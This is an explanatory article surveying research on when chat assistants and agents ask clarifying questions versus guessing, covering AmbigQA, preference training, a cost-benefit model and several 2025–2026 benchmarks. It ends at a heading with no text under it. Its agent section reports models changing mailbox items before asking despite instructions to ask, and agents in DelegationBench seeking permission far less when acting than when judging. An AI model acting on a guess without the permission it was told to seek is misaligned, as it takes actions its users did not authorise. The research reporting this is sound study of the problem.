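# Why chat assistants guess instead of asking clarifying questions

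## What is a clarifying question, and when should an assistant ask one?

A chat assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed requests in ordinary language. Requests are often unclear. The assistant can then guess the meaning and answer, or it can first ask a clarifying question to find out what the user means or needs. Researchers have measured this choice since 2022 and have mostly found that assistants guess. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a question would inconvenience the user and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

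When a user types "convert 5 gallons to litres", the answer is about 18.9 litres for US gallons or 22.7 for imperial gallons, the old British measure. The assistant can reply "18.9 litres", a direct answer that commits to one reading without asking. It can give the same answer and say that it assumed US gallons. It can also give both figures, ask which gallon the user means, or decline because the request is unclear, though declining would be unhelpful here.

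Researchers disagree about which of these replies deserve credit. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back from answering when they should, a model passes if it asks a question, admits the ambiguity, or answers each reading, and fails if it gives a single answer with no caveat. A study that counts only questions would fail some of the replies that pass here, so a low rate of asking doesn't by itself prove bad behaviour.

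### Unclear requests and missing knowledge

The gallons request is ambiguous because it has two plausible readings that call for different answers. "Book a flight to London" is underspecified, meaning that it omits details the answer depends on. The user's goal is clear, but the request leaves out the date, the budget and how many stops the traveller will accept. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with details removed, makes much the same distinction, in that each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a complete answer, while an underspecified task has no solution until someone supplies the missing detail. The distinction is not sharp, since one could equally well describe the gallons request as leaving out the word "US", and it rarely matters when deciding whether to ask.

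A missing detail matters only if it would change the answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely by considering every situation that fits what the user has said so far. If the answer is the same in all of them, the assistant has enough information; if it differs, the request is underspecified. In the paper's example, someone is thinking of an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Telling all four apart requires knowing whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. But if the animal is the shark, the question about gills is enough to identify it, so the number of questions a request needs can depend on the answers.

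*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea in *Ask2Decide*, a benchmark of planning tasks in which only a person knows some of the facts. The tasks are optimisation problems, so a solver can compute exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best plan. Some hidden facts don't change it, and asking about those wastes the person's time, however uncertain the agent is about them.

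In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their queries. They looked at two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using a "deep research" agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report. They collected 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the last version contained information that the first one lacked. Of these, 45% had lacked the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population), 37% the right technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is small, and it excludes queries where the researcher was satisfied or gave up after the first answer. Still, a user who doesn't know the technical term can't be expected to include it, and may not be able to supply it when asked.

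A third source of wrong answers, missing knowledge, looks similar from outside. The request may be clear, but the model doesn't know the answer, and no reply from the user will help. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a model ask when the input is uncertain, abstain when the facts are uncertain, and otherwise answer. To measure how much a perfect clarification could help, the team gave six models trivia questions in the original wording, and then again with each ambiguous question reworded to leave only one reading. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, so the gain on those was about 1 point for the small model and 16 for the larger one. Baan and colleagues attribute the small model's result mostly to missing knowledge, though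 they also suspect that some models stick to a default reading even when the wording rules it out.

### AmbigQA

Those trivia questions come from *AmbigQA*, the dataset behind much of the research on this subject. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built it from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The questions came from an existing collection, and researchers who used it had assumed that every question had one answer. Paid crowdworkers then searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found several, they wrote a minimally changed version of the question for each answer. One person had asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so the workers wrote one question for each date.

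About half of the questions had several answers: 56% in the test portion, 51% in the development portion and 47% in the training portion. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives a figure of "about 56%" for the whole collection, which matches the test share. This figure is best not read as the share of all Google searches that are ambiguous. The test portion over-represents difficult questions, and the training portion had only one worker per question, who probably missed some answers.

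Many of the ambiguities are also subtle. In a sample of 100, the most common kind (39%) was about which event the user meant. For example, a couple in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Others were about whether a count of episodes included a bonus episode, or which of two American football players named Clay Matthews the user meant. Workers often could not see the ambiguity in the question itself and found it only by reading further. Two workers given the same question often gave different sets of answers, and their agreement was 60.8 on a scale where 100 means identical sets. The dataset lists the possible answers but not how often people mean each one, and that information matters a lot for deciding when to ask.

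Min and colleagues preferred systems to list all the answers, each with its reworded question, rather than ask the user for clarification, because a list helps the user immediately and does not prolong the search. Three years later, *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) took the opposite approach with the same material, adding a clarifying question to each of 5,653 ambiguous items so that a system could learn to find out which answer the user wanted.

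### How an assistant is made

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. The pretrained model can continue any document, but its output isn't reliably helpful. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example replies. For the first ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

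Preference training comes next. People, or other models, compare two or more replies to the same conversation and judge which is better, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score, with higher scores for preferred replies. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more replies than people could read. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

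In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said its staff picked an assistant message at random from a conversation, had the model generate several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. When one of the alternatives is a clarifying question, the trainer compares it with an answer, not with the better answer the question might have led to. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why assistants guess.

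The same post's list of limitations includes the one this literature studies. OpenAI wrote that the model would ideally ask a clarifying question when a query was ambiguous, but that its models "usually guess what the user intended". ChatGPT did sometimes ask. In the post's first sample, a programmer pastes in some broken code, and ChatGPT asks what the code should do and whether there is more of it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) still found that models overwhelmingly answered ambiguous questions directly.

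Testing or training an assistant to ask clarifying questions requires thousands of answers to those questions. Researchers mostly get them from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) built an early one in *CLAM*. Their assistant receives a vague question such as "When did he land on the moon?", while the simulator also has the precise version, which names Alan Bean, and uses it to answer the assistant's clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues give their simulator the answer the user wants. They instruct it not to reply if the assistant's question is irrelevant to the ambiguity, and they discard any reply that reveals the answer. Simulated users are convenient because they don't get impatient and always have a precise goal, but this also makes them somewhat unlike real users.

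### When a question is worth its cost

The idea of weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake is older than chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's e-mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. It chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

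Suppose, with made-up values, that filling in an appointment is worth 1 if the user wanted one and 0 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 if the user wanted one (good, but slower) and 0.6 if not (a small nuisance). Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wanted one and 1 if not. If the probability that the user wants an appointment is p, the expected value is p for acting, 0.6 + 0.2p for asking, and 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore best when p is below 0.4, asking is best between 0.4 and 0.75, and acting is best above 0.75. These thresholds depend on circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should need more certainty before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more from inaction, so LookOut should need less.

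With a chat assistant the first option drops out, since the user has already asked for something. What remains is a choice between guessing and asking, and a short calculation covers it. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −L, where L is the harm a wrong answer does over and above being no use. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right. On average, guessing is worth

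p − (1 − p)L.

If the assistant asks, the user has to read the question and type a reply. Call the cost of that c, measured on the same scale, so that c = 0.2 means a fifth of the value of a right answer. Let s be the probability that the answer is right once the user has replied. Asking is then worth

s − (1 − s)L − c.

Subtract the first expression from the second and the terms gather into (s − p)(1 + L) − c. So asking beats guessing when

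(s − p)(1 + L) > c.

The first factor is how much the user's reply improves the odds, and the second is how much hangs on being right.

In the gallon example, suppose four users in five mean US gallons (p = 0.8) and every user can say which gallon they meant (s = 1). For someone idly curious about the size of a fish tank, a wrong figure is useless but harmless (L = 0), so asking is worth it only if the trouble of the question is less than 0.2. For someone measuring out weedkiller, L might be 4. The threshold then rises to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the assistant should ask even if the question is nearly as much trouble as the answer is worth.

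| Harm of a wrong answer (L) | Highest cost at which asking pays, if p = 0.8 | Confidence at which guessing becomes better, if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 98% |

The last column shows why "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" is a poor instruction, since the right cut-off depends on the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game in two versions, one in which naming an animal correctly earned 1 point and one in which a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. In its method, the model estimates the probability of each thing the user might mean, considers the possible replies to a question, and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks only if that improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. This extends the comparison above to any number of readings and replies. With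 a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold found. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its performance depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

*CAPTURE* (2026) also proves a version of the rule for an agent that can accept, reject or ask. Asking is best when the error rate of the best guess exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the reply. If the first error rate is 1 − p and the second is 1 − s, this is the rule with L = 0.

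Few researchers assign a value to c, but Kuhn and colleagues do. They multiply the score for a correct answer by 0.8 if the assistant asked about a question that was already clear. They call the figure arbitrary and say that their results hold for a range of others. It amounts to a c of 0.2, which is exactly the break-even point for the curious fish-keeper. However, their penalty applies only to needless questions, so under their scoring the assistant could have asked about the gallons without losing points.

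The rule also shows that AmbigQA's 56% doesn't establish how often an assistant should ask, because a question with two possible answers may have one that nearly everybody wants. If 98% of users mean the same thing and c is 0.1, a clarifying question is a waste of time even at L = 3. Working out how often to ask requires knowing how often people mean each reading.

The other half of the first factor, s, may be little or no higher than p for two reasons. First, the model may lack the facts. Qwen3-8B gained only about one point on ambiguous questions, which would justify asking (at L = 0) only if the burden on the user were no more than about a hundredth of the value of a right answer. Second, the user may not know the answer to the clarifying question. Somebody who copied "5 gallons" from an old gardening book may not know which kind of gallon it meant, and s is then no higher than p.

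### Corrections, and giving both answers

In a chat, the user can often correct a wrong answer by typing "no, imperial" and have the right figure a few seconds later, whereas the analysis so far has treated wrong answers as final. Let k be the total trouble of a correction, including reading the wrong answer. If users always notice the mistake and the second answer is right, the average trouble is (1 − p)k for guessing and c for asking. With p = 0.8, asking is better only if a correction is more than five times as much trouble as answering a question, and correcting a one-line conversion is plainly not that much trouble.

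In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, a system that, before asking a question, estimates what it would learn by acting first and letting the user object. They tested it on ambiguous questions under two conditions. In one, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method they compared.

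But their simulated user objects whenever the answer misses the intent. A real user who has never heard of the imperial gallon will accept 18.9 litres and mix the weedkiller. For that user, the relevant term is L, not k. Longer answers can hide the mistake too. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research queries, the agents' reports served the original need less well, but the citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

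Giving both figures deals with much of this. "18.9 litres for US gallons, 22.7 for imperial" contains the right answer whichever gallon the user has, and a user who had never heard of the difference learns about it. The user does have to read the extra figure and pick out the right one; call this effort r. If the list covers every interpretation and the user can tell which applies, listing is worth 1 − r, while asking is worth at most 1 − c. So listing beats asking whenever r is less than c, whatever the values of p and L. Reading six more words is surely less trouble than reading a question, typing a reply and waiting.

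Suppose that in the weedkiller case L = 4, p = 0.8, c = 0.1 and r = 0.02. These numbers are invented but plausible. A bare guess is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, and giving both figures is worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Stating the assumption ("18.9 litres, taking these as US gallons") falls between asking and giving both figures. If reading the added words subtracts 0.01 and a correction subtracts 0.3, that reply is worth 1 − 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.93, provided that the user reads the added words.

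The advantage of listing answers shrinks as the number of readings grows, because r rises with each extra answer while the burden of a single question stays about the same. If each answer after the first adds a burden of 0.03 and a question adds 0.1, a list is better for up to four answers and a question is better for five or more. Most factual questions have fewer than four answers. In AmbigQA's test portion, 44% have one answer, 24% two, 16% three and 16% four or more. But the flight to London has 27 possible itineraries with just three dates, three budgets and three attitudes to layovers. Length also matters, since two numbers fit on one line but two versions of a ten-page report are a burden on the reader. When the assistant acts instead of answering, it often can't cover every reading, because a user who needs one flight doesn't want two booked.

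### Shared effort

Psychologists who study conversation have described a similar trade-off without using algebra. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued in *Referring as a collaborative process* that speakers and listeners try to minimise the work they do between them. It is often easier for a speaker to say something roughly adequate and let the listener help than to find a perfect phrase. In one recorded exchange they discuss, a visitor says that he is staying until Monday. The other person isn't sure which Monday and says, more or less, "oh, you mean a week from tomorrow", and the visitor says yes. This clarifying question took a few seconds, and it offered a guess for the visitor to confirm, which is easier than answering "which Monday?".

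*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the knowledge and beliefs that two people share and know they share. Adding to it is called grounding, and a grounding act is a move that checks or signals shared understanding, such as a clarification, a follow-up question or an "uh huh". Clark and Brennan write that people stop once they understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which need not be perfect understanding. A caller repeats every digit of a telephone number but doesn't check a friend's gossip that closely, because L, in the terms used above, is larger for the telephone number.

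They also argued that the way of grounding that takes the least effort depends on the medium. Speaking is easier than typing, and people talking face to face can swap turns almost instantly. Changing turns takes more effort when both people are typing, so each tries to do more within a turn. Their 1991 analysis was of people typing to each other, and it applies only partly to assistants. An assistant doesn't get tired of writing, so nearly all the effort worth saving is the user's reading, typing and waiting. This difference strengthens the case for covering both gallons in one reply.

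It also explains what a stated assumption relies on. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed that a listener who lets the conversation move on has in effect accepted what the speaker said. An assistant that writes "taking these as US gallons" can interpret the user's silence the same way, because the user has seen the assumption and could have objected. If the assistant writes only "18.9 litres", a user who says nothing may have been understood, or may not know that there was a choice.

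## How often do assistants ask, and do they notice that a request is unclear?

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted grounding acts in three sets of conversation logs. They took 55,344 English conversations, one per user, from WildChat, whose users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Another 13,100 came from Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on OpenAI models. For comparison with humans, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant.

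The researchers sorted each message by what it did in the conversation. A clarification is an attempt to establish what the other party meant, while a follow-up builds on what the other party said and asks for something more. A repair corrects a misunderstanding, as when a user says that the code should have been in JavaScript, not Python. A reformulation makes the same request in other words. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations themselves to check its work. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After discussion, their agreement reached 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched theirs fairly well, but the sample contained only seven clarifications, so its accuracy on those is known only roughly.

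The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users did so in 6% of theirs, hence the paper's headline that people clarify three times as often as models. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, about as often as the models, and their users did so in 3%. The ratio is larger in the chatbot logs because the users there had more to clear up.

Follow-ups show a much bigger difference. Chatbot users sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, whereas MultiWOZ users sent only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Some of the human assistants' follow-ups were probably clarifying questions in the ordinary sense. MultiWOZ is largely about finding hotels, restaurants and trains, and the coding scheme would likely count a question like "for which day?" as a follow-up because it seeks more information. An assistant also can't get far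 in this kind of job without asking. Shaikh and colleagues warn that such differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult.

The models wrote more instead of asking. In 45% of their turns, they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Some of that 45% may have served the user well, because the label might also cover a reply that gives both the US and the imperial figure for five gallons.

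Users often had to correct or reword their requests afterwards. These repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of user turns in the chatbot logs and 7% in MultiWOZ. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour.

Early failures in a conversation also predicted later ones. The chance that a WildChat user would signal a failure was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 right after an earlier failure. In Bing Chat, the chances were 0.08 and 0.32. The first misunderstanding may cause the next, but a hard or badly worded request could also go wrong repeatedly, and the logs don't show which happened.

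### Testing models on requests that led to trouble

Shaikh and colleagues then built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the user would correct the assistant's reply, ask for an explanation of it, build on it, or do none of these. They kept the messages that the model predicted correctly and with the most confidence. An assistant passes if it asks for clarification when the model predicted a correction or a request for explanation, asks a follow-up question when the model predicted that the user would build on the reply, and does neither in the remaining cases.

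Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, averaged 23% accuracy. A program that never asks anything is a more useful comparison than the paper's baseline of random choice, which scores 33%. That program would score about 24%, the share of test messages that call for no question, and the models behaved much like it. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was. Reasoning before answering made little difference. The only reasoning model tested, o3-mini, did best on requests that called for milder clarification, but it asked on only 8% of them.

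Not all of these failures would bother a user. One message labeled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a short list of common causes is a good reply to that. Another is a request for a heading for a digital marketing agency. An assistant can write one and let the user ask for changes, since a heading takes seconds to read and replace. The benchmark also includes messages that nobody could answer well without asking, such as code snippets with no instruction.

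A simple prompt changed the behaviour a great deal. When the predictor expected trouble, Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction to ask a clarifying or follow-up question, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested, rose to 54%. So the model could write the questions but needed the predictor to tell it when to ask. The predictor had an advantage in this test, however, because it was closely related to the program that had chosen the test messages.

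### Do assistants see the ambiguity?

An assistant that answers an ambiguous question directly may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie tried to distinguish these possibilities using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which the dataset lists as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on the questions and took three measurements.

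The models first answered the questions, averaging 54% accuracy on the clear ones and 46% on the ambiguous ones. With Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, those averages rose to 67% and 55%.

Next they asked the models to label each question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous" and explain why. The prompt defined an ambiguous question as one with several interpretations, several possible correct answers or too little context. Eight of the ten models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Claude Sonnet labelled 55% correctly, and GPT-4 only 15%.

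Finally, Su and Cardie had another model, GPT-5-nano, mark whether each of the earlier replies contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A reply that answered and also asked counted as asking. Even so, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and most did so on less than 1%. They conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

Recognition looks weaker than that in their own tables, because many models also called the clear questions ambiguous (second column below). All figures are percentages from the runs without retrieved passages.

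| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

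Qwen2.5-14B labeled about 70% of both kinds of question "ambiguous", so its 69.7% shows almost no ability to tell them apart. Across all ten models, the gap between the first two columns averages only 12 points. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap, 24 points, even though its score on the ambiguous questions was the second lowest.

It seems more likely that a model told to look for ambiguity tends to find some than that the labels are at fault. AmbigQA's workers probably missed some readings, so a few "clear" questions may really be ambiguous. But this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o also labeled 65% of the reworded questions ambiguous, and the workers had written those to leave only one reading.

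Claude Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its questions weren't a response to ambiguity. Only Claude Sonnet asked clearly more often where there was something to ask about, and 2.3% of 575 questions is about 13. (The paper's text calls both models Claude 3.5, while one of its tables lists Claude 4.5 versions. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.)

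Models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o's to zero. Many models also became more inclined to call a question clear, which Su and Cardie interpret as models assuming a question is answerable because passages are present, without reasoning about what they contain. The results don't quite support that interpretation, because the average gap between the models' judgments of ambiguous and clear questions widened from 12 points to 21 with passages, and it widened for nine of the ten models. The models got better at telling the two kinds apart while asking even less, which is better evidence for "knowing but not showing" than the headline figures are.

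The asking rates may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the paper says the model was asked to answer "directly", and an instruction like that would discourage questions. Second, the judge's labels are inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge found an answer in 99.5% of replies, a clarifying question in 0.3%, and no refusals, yet it marked only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. Under the judge's instructions, that last figure should have been about 99%. The gap is many times larger than the 0.3% asking rate. Even if every reply in that gap contained a question, though, GPT-4.1 would have asked about 8% of the time.

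The three labels also don't cover replies that answer each interpretation of the request or state an assumption, so the judge would have counted these as guesses.

Wen and colleagues report a similar pattern among research agents, including one running on GPT-5.4. The agents had trouble noticing that a query lacked something important, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking the user. Their searches then relied less on the query's words and more on what the model already associated with the topic.

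### Putting a price on each question

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole conversation, whereas counting questions rewards an assistant for asking and ignores the drawbacks. Its benchmark, RegretBench, gives the assistant an ambiguous question and gives a simulated user one of the question's possible meanings. The assistant may ask up to five questions before answering. It earns 1 point if it reaches the user's meaning and 0 if not. The benchmark then subtracts points for every token (a word or piece of a word) the assistant writes and for questions that don't help, such as one that is unrelated to the ambiguity or comes after the user has already resolved it.

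They then compare the assistant's score with that of a reference planner, a program that has the list of possible meanings and calculates which question is worth asking next. The assistant's regret is how far its score falls below the planner's. Normalised regret divides this by the planner's gain over the best immediate answer, so it is 0 for an assistant that does as well as the planner and 1 for one that does only as well as the best immediate answer.

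| Model | Questions per conversation | Found the right meaning | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 84% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 80% | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74% | 8.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 came closest to the planner, but even they achieved less than half of the available gain. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1 but needed nearly twice as many questions, which cancelled almost all of its gain from asking. K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong.

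K2-Think V2 asked too many questions, about four per conversation, but that explains only part of its very low score of −4.2. Its token penalty per message was also roughly 15 times Gemini's. If its messages had been as short as Gemini's, it would have scored about zero, the same as a model that answers wrongly without asking anything.

GPT-4.1 asked about 0.3% of ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's study but averaged more than one question per conversation in this one. Two differences in the set-up probably account for most of the gap. The prompt examples that Ta and colleagues print have the model mark each message as either a question or an answer, which reminds it at every turn that asking is allowed. They also kept only questions whose ambiguity is visible from the wording and where no meaning dominates. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts have that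 name, but dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone means the footballer. How often a model asks therefore depends on its instructions and the questions it is given, and is not a fixed trait of the model.

The same choices make asking look better than it would in ordinary use. The simulated user is equally likely to mean any of the listed readings, so no guess is better than another. The penalty for asking also counts only the assistant's words and ignores the time the user spends reading, typing and waiting. When Ta and colleagues made the simulated user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from about one question per conversation to two, and found the right meaning slightly less often. They also tested product search, where the assistant has to find out which of several products the shopper wants. The best of the three models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, had a normalised regret of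 0.99, so its two or three questions per conversation gained almost nothing over an immediate recommendation. Grok 4.1 Fast asked the most questions and did much worse than an immediate recommendation would have.

### Health questions

A wrong guess can do more harm when the question is about someone's symptoms. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for premature closure, doctors' term for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study used questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had labelled and written scoring criteria for.

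Physicians judged that the requests in 181 of the conversations lacked needed context but showed no sign of danger. The models answered these without asking in 73% of cases (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1). When one patient described little beyond recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice. Failure rates were only 5% to 36% for another 180 requests that lacked context and might have been urgent. Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing information when nothing looks alarming.

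That may be so, but the two sets of figures count different kinds of failure. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without seeking clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without suitably urging the patient to get care. A model that never asked anything but told every urgent patient to go to hospital would have failed the low-risk questions and passed the urgent ones, so the figures don't show that models ask more when the stakes are high.

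The instructions also encouraged the models to answer. The standard prompt instructed them to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". A second version instructed them to recommend immediate care in emergencies and to express uncertainty when they lacked information. It lowered the failure rate across all 861 HealthBench questions in the study by 4 to 8 points. But it didn't mention asking the patient questions, so it was a weak test of whether a prompt can get a model to ask. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, and it scored best on these questions. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.685).

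The 73% to 96% range is worth taking seriously because physicians, rather than a rule written by the researchers, decided which requests needed more context. When the physicians thought a request had enough information, the models asked or escalated in only 3.5% of cases, so they could have asked much more often before becoming a nuisance.

In a separate test, Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 exam questions for American doctors and allowed the models to abstain. The models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Telling them to abstain unless they were highly confident lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. The test involved no ambiguity and no user to consult, so at least some of the models' tendency to answer is unrelated to how they interpret people's intentions.

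### Newer models and agents

Measurements from autumn 2026 cover later models, but mostly as agents, which act on a user's files, mail or code. An agent's wrong guess can be harder to undo than a chat assistant's, for example if it has already sent an email.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 45 ambiguous office tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The system prompt told the models to ask a short question instead of guessing. They changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs, with rates from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 11% when the item stood largely on its own and 76% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a series of recurring meetings. Because the models were allowed to ask in every case, the most likely explanation for this difference is that they failed to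 notice ambiguity that lay in the mailbox rather than in the request.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, compared what models say about an action with what they do. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, first judged proposed actions, choosing whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Then they carried out the same tasks with tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when doing the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Su and Cardie found a similar gap in older models that were giving answers rather than taking actions. However, most of the *DelegationBench* scenarios concern permission, which an agent can need even when it knows exactly what the user means. Pochampally also gave the models the same decisions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4 to 52 percentage points.

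Some newer systems ask often. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for users of supercomputers, tested on 288 questions. Running on Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant asked a clarifying question 145 times, and it answered only 3 times when it should have asked which system the user was working on. On GPT-5.6, it asked 69 times and made that mistake 15 times. The developers then made a change that reduced the questions. Compared with a control run, questions on the Claude model fell from 128 to 101, and these mistakes rose from 4 to 9. The Claude version's original rate of about half of all requests is far higher than the 0.2% to 4.9% for ambiguous questions in the AmbigQA test, although a help desk whose answers depend on the machine has far more reason to ask.

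Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions of everyday use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Claude itself made these classifications. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

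### Would asking have paid?

Most of the precise figures come from one-line factual questions with short answers. People also ask chat assistants for cover letters, debugging, recipes and advice, and the results may not apply to those requests. A cover letter for the wrong job wastes several minutes, so a clarifying question is more useful there than when someone asks for a film's release date. But the user can also say what is wrong with a draft, which many people find easier than answering questions about a letter that doesn't exist yet.

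None of these studies measured how often real users meant something other than what the assistant assumed, but the WildChat logs allow a rough calculation. Suppose the 12% chance that a user signals a failure at the start of a conversation is also the share of first answers in which the assistant misread the request, and that a question would have prevented every misreading. An assistant that asked every user would then ask about eight questions for each correction it avoided, so asking everyone is worthwhile only if a correction is more than eight times as much trouble as a question. Correcting a heading obviously isn't that much trouble. The true share of misreadings could be higher, because some users give up or never notice, or lower, because users also correct answers that were bad for other reasons.

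An assistant could question far fewer people if it could tell which ones it needed to ask. The predictor that Shaikh and colleagues trained to do this had an average score of 0.61, where 0.5 is random guessing. Roughly, this means that given one opening message that led to a particular outcome and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 61% of the time. It was a small model that saw only the user's message, so a better one might do well. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples and the same task, scored 0.51.

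## Does preference training teach assistants to guess?

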